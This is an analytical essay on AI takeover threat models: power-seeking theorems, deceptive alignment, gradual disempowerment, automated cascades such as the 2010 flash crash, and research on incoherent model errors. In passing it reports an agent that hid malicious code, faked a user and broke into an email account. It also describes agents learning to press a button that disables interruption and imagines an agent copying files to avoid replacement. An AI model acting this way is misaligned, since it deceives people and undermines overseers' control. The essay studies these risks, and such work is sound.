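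In Ajeya Cotra's well-known account of AI takeover, a system trained for reward comes to value reward itself and seizes control to secure more of it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that to go from gaming its score to seizing control, this system would need a preference that stays the same across tasks, extends beyond the current round of training, and guides its plans. Training on scores doesn't obviously produce such a preference, because a system that cared only about its score on the current task could do just as well.

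It is also unclear what "reward" would mean to a system once training ends and nobody is giving it any. The system might try to maximise a number in a data centre forever, or it might fall back on the habits that earned reward before. The essay compares this to people who lose their religious faith, who don't usually devote themselves to working out what God would have wanted if he existed. Such a system might flatter and mislead people whenever someone was grading it, and behave fairly ordinarily the rest of the time.

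The essay finds the same assumption in the story of *deceptive alignment*, which Evan Hubinger has developed in most detail. In that story, a system behaves well in training only because doing so serves a hidden long-term goal. A common argument for expecting this is that many hidden goals would lead to good behaviour in training, while few systems would value exactly what people value. But this argument works only if there is an independent reason to think the system has a lasting goal at all.

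Christiano's own example involves more planning than the boat race did. In Field's account, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge set by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the code's maintainers got in the way, the agent hid what it had done and created a false user to argue that the code was acceptable. It also broke into a maintainer's email. A false supporter helps only by affecting someone else's decision, so the agent probably predicted that effect, though it could have been repeating a trick from its training data. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent had a goal beyond the challenge. The case therefore supports Soares on how an agent may treat people who stand in its way, but it is much weaker evidence for the lasting goals in Cotra's and Hubinger's stories.

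Christiano's definition of a takeover assumes much more. As Wells quotes him, AI systems are "pursuing goals" and "call the shots", and neither an ordinary person nor even the US president could stop them, any more than one person could stop the US military. Such systems would have to keep control while governments and armies tried to take it back. It is hard to see how they could do this for long without predicting what their opponents would do, although they might have gained control through many short plans rather than one long plan to take over.

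## Can a system seek power without planning to?

A system would probably need to plan to keep control if governments and armies opposed it, but it might gain or keep some power without predicting anything. Whether this counts as seeking power depends on the definition, and the best-known mathematical results on the subject use a definition based on what a system does.

### Counting goals

Suppose a robot is standing next to its own off switch. If it presses the switch, it stays off for good. Otherwise, it enters a hallway that leads to a kitchen, a garage and a garden, picks one of the three and stays there. There are four possible endings, and the robot's goal is a ranking of them. If each ending is equally likely to be ranked first, staying on is the better choice for three quarters of the possible goals.

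The best policy for any of these goals fits in a small table. For a goal that puts the garage first, the table needs two entries: next to the switch, enter the hallway; in the hallway, go to the garage. A robot that looks up its actions in this table avoids shutdown every time. It makes no plans or predictions and has no representation of being off, although whoever wrote the table may have planned.

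Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general versions of this result. Their environments have a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there on, averaged over a range of reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s)-R(s)\right]$$

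Here V*(s) is the most reward that any policy could collect starting from state *s*, discounted by γ for each step of delay. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the reward for each of the robot's endings is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The hallway has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws. An action seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternatives do, regardless of how the agent chose the action.

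Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, so that they don't have to assume some goals are likelier than others. Suppose the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another. Roughly, the first action is then the better choice under at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the second. Shutdown is usually a state the agent can never leave, so it offers only one option. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while escaping leaves thousands of possible endings. Escaping is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

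That proof covers only optimal policies, which real systems rarely have. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition called *retargetability*. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it to other outcomes. If a goal makes the robot press the switch, swapping the rank of "off" with that of the kitchen, the garage or the garden gives three new goals that keep the robot on. Each new goal comes from only one original goal, so the goals that favour staying on outnumber those that favour switching off by three to one.

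Even a robot that ignored its goal and picked one of the four endings at random would stay on three quarters of the time. It would still need some ability, because it has to reach the ending it picked. Turner and Tadepalli point out that driving to a randomly chosen destination is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to the rewards can redirect it to the rest of the temple. A later algorithm that explores much better can probably be redirected. An agent might be able to reach many outcomes because it plans or because it was trained for a long time, and the theorem holds either way.

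### What the count leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can infer little from such theorems about how a trained system will behave. In one of his objections, a thought experiment called Dreamland, the robot's developers replace its single "off" state with ten idle states. In each one, the robot counts a different flock of sheep, and it can move between flocks but never leave Dreamland. Ten of the thirteen possible endings are now harmless, so the best ending is in Dreamland for about 77 per cent of goals.

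A sophisticated agent would surely see that counting sheep in Dreamland is much the same as being off, so the number of states is not a good guide to what it would choose. If it were, developers could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. This leaves the theorems intact but undermines the inference from "most reward functions favour staying on" to "a real agent will probably resist shutdown".

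Thorstad also objects that an agent could not easily have had most of the shuffled goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Mathematically, there is a version of him with those preferences swapped, and adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more versions that favour a crime, but this doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Training doesn't assign goals at random either. Turner and colleagues partly accept this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

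How hard it is depends partly on whether AI systems interpret instructions sensibly. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Carlsmith had already answered this sort of argument in 2021. He expected capable systems to understand what people want, and thought the hard part was getting them to pursue it. A model's answer in a chat is also fairly weak evidence of what it would do as an agent during a long task.

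Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also starts from random desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that such desires favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or allow more choices later, but he finds no general bias towards survival. His example is an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, every plan except taking the safe option immediately starts with roulette. An agent with random desires will therefore usually play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying.

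Gallow's results fit the robot by the switch, since staying on leaves it with more choices. But survival doesn't always leave an agent with more choices. He also warns that a bias can make an outcome more likely without making it likely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they seldom say either.

According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), an agent whose goal takes time to achieve does worse if someone shuts it down too early, regardless of what an agent with random desires would favour. Most jobs that people would give an agent have goals of this kind. But this applies only to an agent that treats shutdown as a loss when it chooses what to do, so it is more a reason to expect planners to resist shutdown than evidence that other systems would.

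Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He treats power as the range of gambles an agent can choose between. If an agent that stays alive could do nothing and get the same results as if it had died, survival can only widen its range. But in many real choices, neither option simply gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally should take the first option, which guarantees success, while the second succeeds only five times in six. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second, which succeeds half the time instead of a third of the time.

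Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. He thinks it may predict very little in a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky. But the agents he models always choose what best serves their goals. Whether a system that doesn't weigh up consequences seeks power depends on which behaviour its training has strengthened.

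### Power-seeking as a habit

Suppose an office robot learns from rewards and earns 10 points for each delivery. A supervisor in the short corridor stops it half the time. A detour avoids her but loses the robot 1 point. The robot averages 5 points through the short corridor and 9 by the detour, so it learns to take the detour. It can learn this without any model of what a supervisor is or any prediction that she would stop it.

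In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether agents learn to avoid interruption. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal, passing a square where it got stuck half the time, which represented people interrupting it. A button off the direct route disabled the interruption. An agent trained with an algorithm called A2C learned to press the button, while one trained with Rainbow went straight to the goal and was still interrupted half the time. Rainbow learns how good the best actions would be, whether or not an interruption stops the agent from taking them. Neither algorithm has a built-in planner, so the experiment suggests that training can produce a habit of avoiding interruption without one. It also suggests that developers may be able to prevent this habit by changing how an agent learns.

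A habit of gathering resources can arise in the same way. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It chopped as fast as possible, which worked well there but led to deforestation in new environments. He doubts that such mistakes would scale up to catastrophe, because the known examples mostly involve very simple systems. He also expects training in a wide range of environments to make such mistakes rarer.

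Carlsmith described a more general version of this route in a footnote to his 2021 report. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain kind of outcome in many complicated circumstances. If that behaviour should carry over to a new circumstance where seeking power would promote the same outcome, we should expect the system to seek power there. Carlsmith doesn't mention planning or strategic awareness in this argument.

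The argument assumes that the behaviour will carry over to new situations, which Carlsmith recognised as its weak point. If the office robot has learned to get around locked doors, wet floors and parked trolleys, it may also get around a guard who is trying to stop it. But if its developers penalised it whenever it dodged a person, it may have learned to stop for guards. Carlsmith thought the argument was weaker for systems trained to get results without visible power-seeking, which is how any sensible developer would try to train them.

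He told Garfinkel that he preferred the versions with planning. He accepted that training could produce unthinking routines that look like power-seeking, and admitted he was surprised by how much AI could do with such routines, but he still pictured power-seeking systems as planners. The difference matters because a planner can work out that power is useful the first time an opportunity arises, while a habit has to come from earlier situations in which similar behavior worked.

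### Does the danger need internal search?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and his co-authors argue that the main danger comes from networks that search internally for ways to meet an objective of their own. In a new environment, such a network may remain just as capable but pursue the wrong thing, while a network without an objective seems more likely to stop working. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't require internal goals, but they similarly speculate that a highly capable real agent may have them and pursue them using a model of its environment.

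Matthew Barnett disagreed in *Malign Generalization without Internal Search* (2020). He described an agent that only identifies which of several situations it is in and runs the matching routine. In his example, developers train the agent to land a spacecraft on the moon. Two flags mark the landing pad, but during training the pad is also always red. The agent learns rules such as "if there is red ground to the left, fire the thrusters that move the craft left". On a later mission, the pad is blue and a crater is red, so the agent steers competently into the crater.

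The lander never compares routes or predicts where they lead. More information about the moon wouldn't help, because the lander already locates the red ground correctly. Real agents have made similar mistakes. Thorstad reports that an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But that behaviour alone doesn't show whether the network was searching internally.

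Barnett's example is a convincing case of competent, harmful behaviour without search, but a much less convincing case of power-seeking, because landing in a crater doesn't give the agent control over anything. He suggested that agents with the same structure could become very capable if their routines were powerful enough. One routine might prove theorems, and another might find the fastest route to Paris. Finding a route involves planning, so the whole system would plan in the loose sense, but it might have no part that considers whether to gain power. A bad rule about when to run each routine could still be dangerous, and a developer who looked only for a hidden planner with its own objective could miss it.

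### Borrowed strategies

A language model can learn strategies that it has never practised. People have written a great deal about how to win allies, hide money and discredit critics, and the strategies they describe were often carefully planned. A model that learns to predict this text may reproduce the strategies without working out why they succeed.

Suppose a company's accounting agent reads an email saying that another system will replace it on Friday. In many stories, a clerk in this position copies the important files or makes sure nobody else understands the accounts. The agent might do the same because that is how such stories continue.

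Imitation can also make a model safer, since the model may copy people's scruples along with their strategies. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* suggests that a helpful model might choose from a set of "human-like" plans to suit each request, without a lasting goal of its own. Which people it copies could depend on its training and the prompt.

Borrowed strategies are probably more flexible than habits learned by trial and error, because people also write about what to do when a strategy goes wrong. The accounting agent, for example, may have read what a fraudster tells an auditor who starts asking questions. But the people who worked out these strategies had bodies, bank accounts and legal rights, so some of the strategies would be useless to software. An agent that checks whether a strategy would work in its own case before using it is planning, while one that doesn't check will sometimes copy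 a strategy that makes no sense for it.

Some people think human agency is largely learned patterns too. On this view, most school-leavers who apply to university do so because people like them apply, not because they have compared the long-term results of their options. Someone who founds a technology company follows an established role that comes with advice about hiring, persistence and raising money. Routines that happened to achieve goals brought people status, so others copied those routines, and over many generations human behaviour came to look more goal-directed than the thinking behind it.

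The evidence for this view is mostly introspective, and people can easily be wrong about how their own minds work. The view also doesn't imply that people never plan. Someone who lists her options and imagines how each would turn out is planning, even if she learned to do this from others. Still, the view weakens the inference from human history that gaining power requires planning. People have gained enormous power over other animals, but this may be due less to individual foresight than to copying what worked. A system that learned from the written record could inherit some of the results.

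### New situations and determined opponents

The main objection to all of these routes is that reflexes fail when circumstances change. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* gives the example of a cactus, which grows spines in a greenhouse even though nothing there will eat it. A rat is more flexible. If a rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it, and an experimenter then places the rat six steps away, it will probably walk all six.

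A system that relies on reflexes has more trouble when its opponents adapt. Suppose the office supervisor moves to the detour and stops the robot every time. If the robot no longer learns, it will keep taking the detour and never make another delivery. If it does learn, and each failure moves its estimate of the detour's value a hundredth of the way towards the new result, the supervisor will catch it 51 times before it goes back to the short corridor. She can then return to that corridor within a minute. A planner could work out from one failure that she had moved. The robot's repeated failures also give people plenty of warning that something is wrong.

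This objection doesn't hold everywhere. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained plays well without searching, even against people who adapt after every move. But it learned from a program that does search, and the rules of chess never change. Nobody has a comparable set of examples of outwitting a government that is trying to shut a system down, and the government could change its methods in ways no example covered.

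Even if the objection is right, a system that doesn't plan could still do harm, mostly in situations where nobody is resisting yet. Suppose a million copies of an agent have learned to reserve more computing power than they need, because running out used to reduce their reward. Each copy takes only a little, and no copy has to predict or defeat anyone. The total could still be large before people notice, and by then they may depend on the agents too heavily to switch them all off at once. A habit that was harmless in training could also do damage quickly by disabling a safety system before anyone can react. Once people understand what is happening and start to resist, a system without foresight would need a habit or a borrowed strategy that happened to work against each new countermeasure.

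## Which catastrophes could happen without a planning AI?

A system that doesn't plan would struggle against people who kept changing how they tried to stop it. It could still contribute to a catastrophe if people did the planning. Many such systems together could also cause a disaster that nobody planned, either slowly or within minutes.

### When people supply the plan

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that combine advanced capability with planning and an understanding of power. Some of his readers have replied that a system with only the capability could be just as dangerous if the person using it supplied the planning and the understanding of power.

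One example adapts Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a highly capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In Bostrom's story, the AI works out that it could make more by taking over the world's resources, including the matter in human bodies, and does so. In the modified version, the AI is brilliant at technical work but has no strategy and doesn't understand power. A man who wants power divides his scheme into steps the AI can carry out, makes the strategic decisions himself, hides the operation and extends it as his power grows, until everyone else is dead or under his control.

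The paperclips no longer matter in this version because the man wanted power from the start, whereas Bostrom's point was that a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster. A more realistic case is an intelligence agency with a system that excels at breaking into computers and swaying public opinion. Officials decide when to act, when to stay hidden and how to respond if the other side notices. The work was divided similarly with Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, where people spent years planning the operation and the program supplied the technical means.

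Some misuse requires much less strategy than ruling a country, which takes planning for as long as anyone resists. A person who wants to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon may lack expertise more than a plan, and a system that only answers questions might supply some of that expertise. The attacker also doesn't have to hold power afterwards.

One objection is that the person and the machine together form a planner with all three of Carlsmith's properties. He already allows several AI systems to have them jointly, as in his example of the automated chief executive. I think the objection is logically correct, since these catastrophes still involve planning, though not by an AI. But the distinction still matters because human-directed systems differ from autonomous ones in how people can detect them, prevent the harm and limit its scale.

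People who direct an AI have to send it instructions, pay for computing power and coordinate with accomplices, which leaves traces. An autonomous planner might keep its plan in its activations, where it would be much harder to find. But the traces help only if someone independent can see them. A company that runs a model for its customers can look for suspicious requests, but no outsider can if the customers run the model on their own computers or if the company itself is misusing it.

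Governments also have long experience of preventing crime by controlling access to dangerous things and threatening punishment. These methods don't solve the technical problem of what an autonomous system will pursue. They also work least well on the most powerful offenders, such as the intelligence agency in the example, which is part of the government that would have to stop it.

One person can direct only so many AI systems when the work needs a new decision every few minutes, and an autonomous planner has no such limit. But one person can send a single order to a million machines. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, and obedient machines would remove that check even if they did no planning. The limit on human attention also gives users a reason to hand strategic decisions to an AI, because a rival who does so can move faster. The AI might therefore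 end up doing much of the planning in a scheme that humans began planning themselves.

People who make this argument also expect misuse to come before an autonomous takeover, because misuse requires less of the AI. That would matter most during a long period when AI systems were extremely skilled but couldn't plan. Companies already sell agents that write and revise plans for long tasks, so any such period now looks short.

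### Getting what people can measure

The first half of Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes a catastrophe that no person or machine intends. It begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to measure whether someone has helped Bob decide if Alice deserves his vote. Similarly, the police can count reported crimes more easily than all the crimes committed.

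Institutions already drift towards pursuing what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to make this worse by letting them test enormous numbers of strategies against a score. For example, a police force might judge its software by how few complaints the force receives. The software tries twenty versions of the complaints form and keeps the one that brings in the fewest, which is long and confusing. People give up halfway through, so the score improves while the police become less accountable. This can happen without the software predicting that people will give up or any official wanting them to.

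For a while, people can notice such failures and correct the measures. As the systems grow more complicated, people have to automate the corrections too, and those rely on measures that can also go wrong. Reformers may sense a problem but be unable to locate it. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Meanwhile, most people are getting richer, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The other half of his essay, about systems that seek influence for themselves, is closer to Carlsmith's account.

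Some systems in Christiano's whimper scenario are more complex than the complaints software and would plan, by predicting Bob's behaviour and searching for actions that change his vote. But each system pursues its own measure, and none of them plans the overall result.

Carl Shulman doubted in the comments that such a partial loss of control could last. He argued that people who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who could no longer undo it would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano conceded that the first half of the essay was misleading about timing, because the decline could look very brief to an onlooker. He had focused on that period because he thought it contained the last chances to change course.

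### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures keep serving human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. A government that needs its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even if it cares little about them.

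AI that replaces human labour and judgement weakens both kinds of influence. In the economy, people lose their wages and then their part in business decisions. AI systems produce more of the culture, and ideas that would once have died out because they made people unproductive can now spread. A state that gets its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others easier. For instance, companies can spend their profits lobbying for more automation, while the media make automation seem normal.

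The process could start well before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, they may outcompete them even when their work reflects human values less well.

Each step toward a catastrophe can be reasonable for whoever takes it. In a discussion of *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, one commenter compares AI to a button that pays a million dollars per press but warms the earth by a fraction of a degree. If the fraction is a ten-thousandth, 30,000 presses warm the earth by three degrees. Everyone who presses the button may already understand this, so better foresight does not help unless people can also agree to stop.

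*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that power is more likely to become concentrated in a few human hands. People who lose their wages may still receive income from the shares, land and computers they own. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could push those wages down by quickly making more AI systems, and governments could tax the rest. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. The essay treats a scenario in which all humans lose power even though technical alignment is solved as about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

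In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors says that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. In an arms race, the more sophisticated representatives might compete to be first to commit to positions they couldn't back down from. The less sophisticated ones might reject a complicated power-sharing deal, fearing it would eventually leave them powerless. The co-author isn't certain of this, and says it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

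The objection about ownership seems strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is much less reassuring for the billions of people who own very little. If a few thousand owners controlled the world permanently, nearly all of humanity would still be disempowered, even if no AI had sought that result.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, arguing that gradual scenarios contain many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people have usually responded to disruptive technology by forming movements, demanding laws and sometimes fighting. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects the prospect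 of advanced AI to provoke major upheavals, possibly before the technology arrives.

He is right that the scenario needs an explanation of why resistance fails. Christiano offers a partial one, in which reformers can't identify the fault and cautious countries lose out to their competitors. This is plausible for problems as subtle as a misleading complaints form, but less so for mass unemployment, which people would notice immediately.

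*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In its example, AI takes over people's jobs until they can't afford to live. This could begin with systems that don't plan, but much of the work of managers, generals and ministers is planning. AI that replaced them completely would almost certainly have to plan, even if it never planned to disempower anyone.

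### Thirty-six minutes in May

Simple automated systems can also do damage by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. It began in the market for E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The times below are p.m., New York time, and mostly come from the official investigation by two US regulators, as quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010).

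| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | The price has fallen 5.1 per cent, and buy orders are below 1 per cent of their level that morning. The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 |
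| 3:08 | E-minis are nearly back to their earlier price |

The company was protecting itself against a fall in the value of shares it already owned. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the company could have sold the contracts in one block or had a person manage the sale. Instead, it used a program set to target 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

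This rule works badly when other programs are trading the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts, then began reselling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official figures showing that in 14 seconds just before the pause, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The selling program responded to trading volume, which didn't show how many buyers were left. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, its target would rise from 900 a minute to 7,200, even if nobody new wanted to buy.

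The regulators found that the sale triggered the crash when traders were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading in the direction the price was moving. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so deliberate manipulation may also have contributed. None of these explanations requires a program that planned a crash.

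The damage was limited partly because prices can recover in a way that people and buildings can't. The companies behind the shares had the same factories and customers at 3:08 as at 2:32, so buyers had a reason to return. The exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades. The automatic five-second pause interrupted the cascade, even though five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably do little harm to the market's ability to allocate money and risk, and they recommend using short pauses more often.

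A similar chain of reactions could be far worse where the actions are irreversible. If two countries' automated defences each treated the other's alert as a sign of attack, they could escalate in seconds, and nobody could undo a missile strike. Neither system would need a strategy. It would be enough for each to follow a rule that made sense on its own but that its designers hadn't tested against the other side's rule.

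### The planning overhang

Models that don't pursue goals could also make a later agent more dangerous. A language model can become good at forecasting and planning when asked, without pursuing any goal of its own. As soon as someone builds an agent that does pursue a goal, the agent can use the model to decide what to do next. Even an early agent with a harmful goal might therefore plan well. Many people once expected early agents to plan badly and improve gradually, so that people could learn from the failures of any with harmful goals.

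Some writers call this store of unused ability a *planning overhang*, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which spare computers let a new AI program run on a huge scale at once. The overhang would help agents more than people, because a model that plans about as well as a person adds little to what people can already do but could greatly improve an agent that can hardly plan. Surprisingly, this suggests that developers should build agents sooner, before the models those agents can consult get better.

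The mechanism is plausible, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly performance can change when developers alter only the harness. But companies now put new models into agents almost immediately, which leaves little time for a large overhang to build. An overhang would be a bigger concern if developers kept strong planning models out of agents for years, as some proposals for tool-like AI would require, and someone then put them into agents.

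An agent would also need continued access to the model. If the model's owner could see the agent's questions, the owner could block them. An agent with its own copy would be harder to stop. This is a reason to worry about the theft or free release of a very good planning model, even if the model has never acted on its own.

### Adapting to resistance

A planning AI would be harder to stop than most of these systems because it could prepare for countermeasures before people used them. Suppose an official discovers that the complaints form is confusing and replaces it. The software won't try to keep the old form, but it will test variations on the new one and may find another that discourages complaints. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way, without foresight. Christiano expects millions of systems that adapt like this to frustrate large attempts at reform. But they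 can adapt only after a reform has begun to affect their scores, whereas a planner might hide the evidence before the official looked for it, or try to have the official dismissed.

The selling program in the flash crash couldn't adapt even that much. It followed the same rule throughout and did nothing to get around the five-second pause. Misuse does involve an opponent who anticipates resistance, but that opponent is a human who needs sleep and whom other people can arrest or bargain with.

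People have a good chance of recovering from any disaster that leaves them the means to recover, unless they face an opponent that keeps up with them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and every realistic way of restoring it. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* examines how that could happen if every AI system shut down when told to. One possible way is through dependence. If AI ran a country's farms, hospitals and power stations for long enough, everyone might forget how to run them. People could still switch the systems off, but many would die before the survivors relearned how to manage without them.

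## Do long-running agents fail by pursuing goals or by losing them?

A planning AI is hardest to stop if it keeps pursuing the same harmful goal for as long as people oppose it. An AI that starts well and then drifts from its task could still do terrible damage if it were running a power station, but people could treat it much as they treat other unreliable machinery. Evidence about which failure to expect comes partly from measurements of how models go wrong on test questions, and partly from a series of cases in 2026 in which agents broke into real computer systems during tests.

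### Steady errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used a standard statistical tool to tell the two failures apart. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} \qquad\qquad \text{Incoherence} = \frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

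Suppose a landlord repeatedly asks two agents what share of the budget to spend on repairs, and the right answer is 0.5. The first agent's answers average 0.7 and typically fall within 0.1 of that. Its squared bias is 0.04 and its variance is 0.01, so it is 20 per cent incoherent and behaves as if it favours repairs. The second agent's answers average about 0.64 but typically land about 0.24 above or below that. Its squared bias is 0.02 and its variance is 0.06, so it is 75 per cent incoherent, and it would be hard to say what it is aiming at.

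Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Some questions came from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. In SWE-bench, the models tried to repair real software, and the researchers recorded which of the project's tests each repair passed. The models also answered questions meant to reveal dangerous inclinations. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time. This doesn't look like a settled wish to stay on, though some answers may have differed only in wording.

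Errors became more incoherent on every kind of task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models may reason for longer just because a question is hard, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was substantially more incoherent than the shorter half, but about equally accurate.

That still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since a model that has become incoherent may write more as a result. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget on GPQA, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning were the cause, incoherence should have risen with the larger budget.

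Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, did better on everything. Their remaining errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but as incoherent or more so on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seem to have learned what to aim for sooner than how to keep aiming for it over many steps.

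Combining attempts reduces the scatter. If the landlord averaged six of the second agent's answers, the variance would fall from 0.06 to 0.01 and the incoherence from 75 to 33 per cent, while the bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls this way. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't combine attempts, because it can't undo an action such as deleting a file and try it again. It would have to catch its mistakes as it worked, like the billing agent, which tested each part of its repair.

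### Accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They also give a theoretical reason to expect this.

Training doesn't pick systems at random, which weakens the argument that developers would have to work hard to produce a system that steadily pursues one fixed objective. That argument rests on rarity: a language model that writes or acts traces a path through an enormous space of possible states, and hardly any of the systems that could trace such paths steadily pursue one objective. Counting the possible goals that favour staying switched on has the same weakness. Hardly any possible systems can repair a billing program either, and developers have put great effort into producing the ones that can.

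One objection to these measurements is that incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If the first agent's squared bias fell from 0.04 to 0.005 and its variance from 0.01 to 0.005, its incoherence would rise from 20 to 50 per cent, even though both kinds of error had shrunk. The larger Qwen3 models followed roughly this pattern on the hardest questions.

Scattered answers can also come from ignorance. A student who doesn't know the answer to an exam question may guess differently each time, even though she always wants to pass. Hägele and colleagues reduced this problem by letting some of the models give probabilities instead of a single choice. The problem is harder to avoid in long tasks, where an agent that keeps the same goal but misunderstands its surroundings makes moves that look aimless, as GPT-OSS-20B often did in its walled grid.

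A more serious limitation is that these tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. They were therefore unlikely to find a model that steadily pursued the wrong thing because it had been trained to. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training objective is badly specified, this source of bias would come to dominate as the other errors shrink, so they recommend more research on it. Christiano's fear that models learn to game their scores concerns this case, so the results do little to address it.

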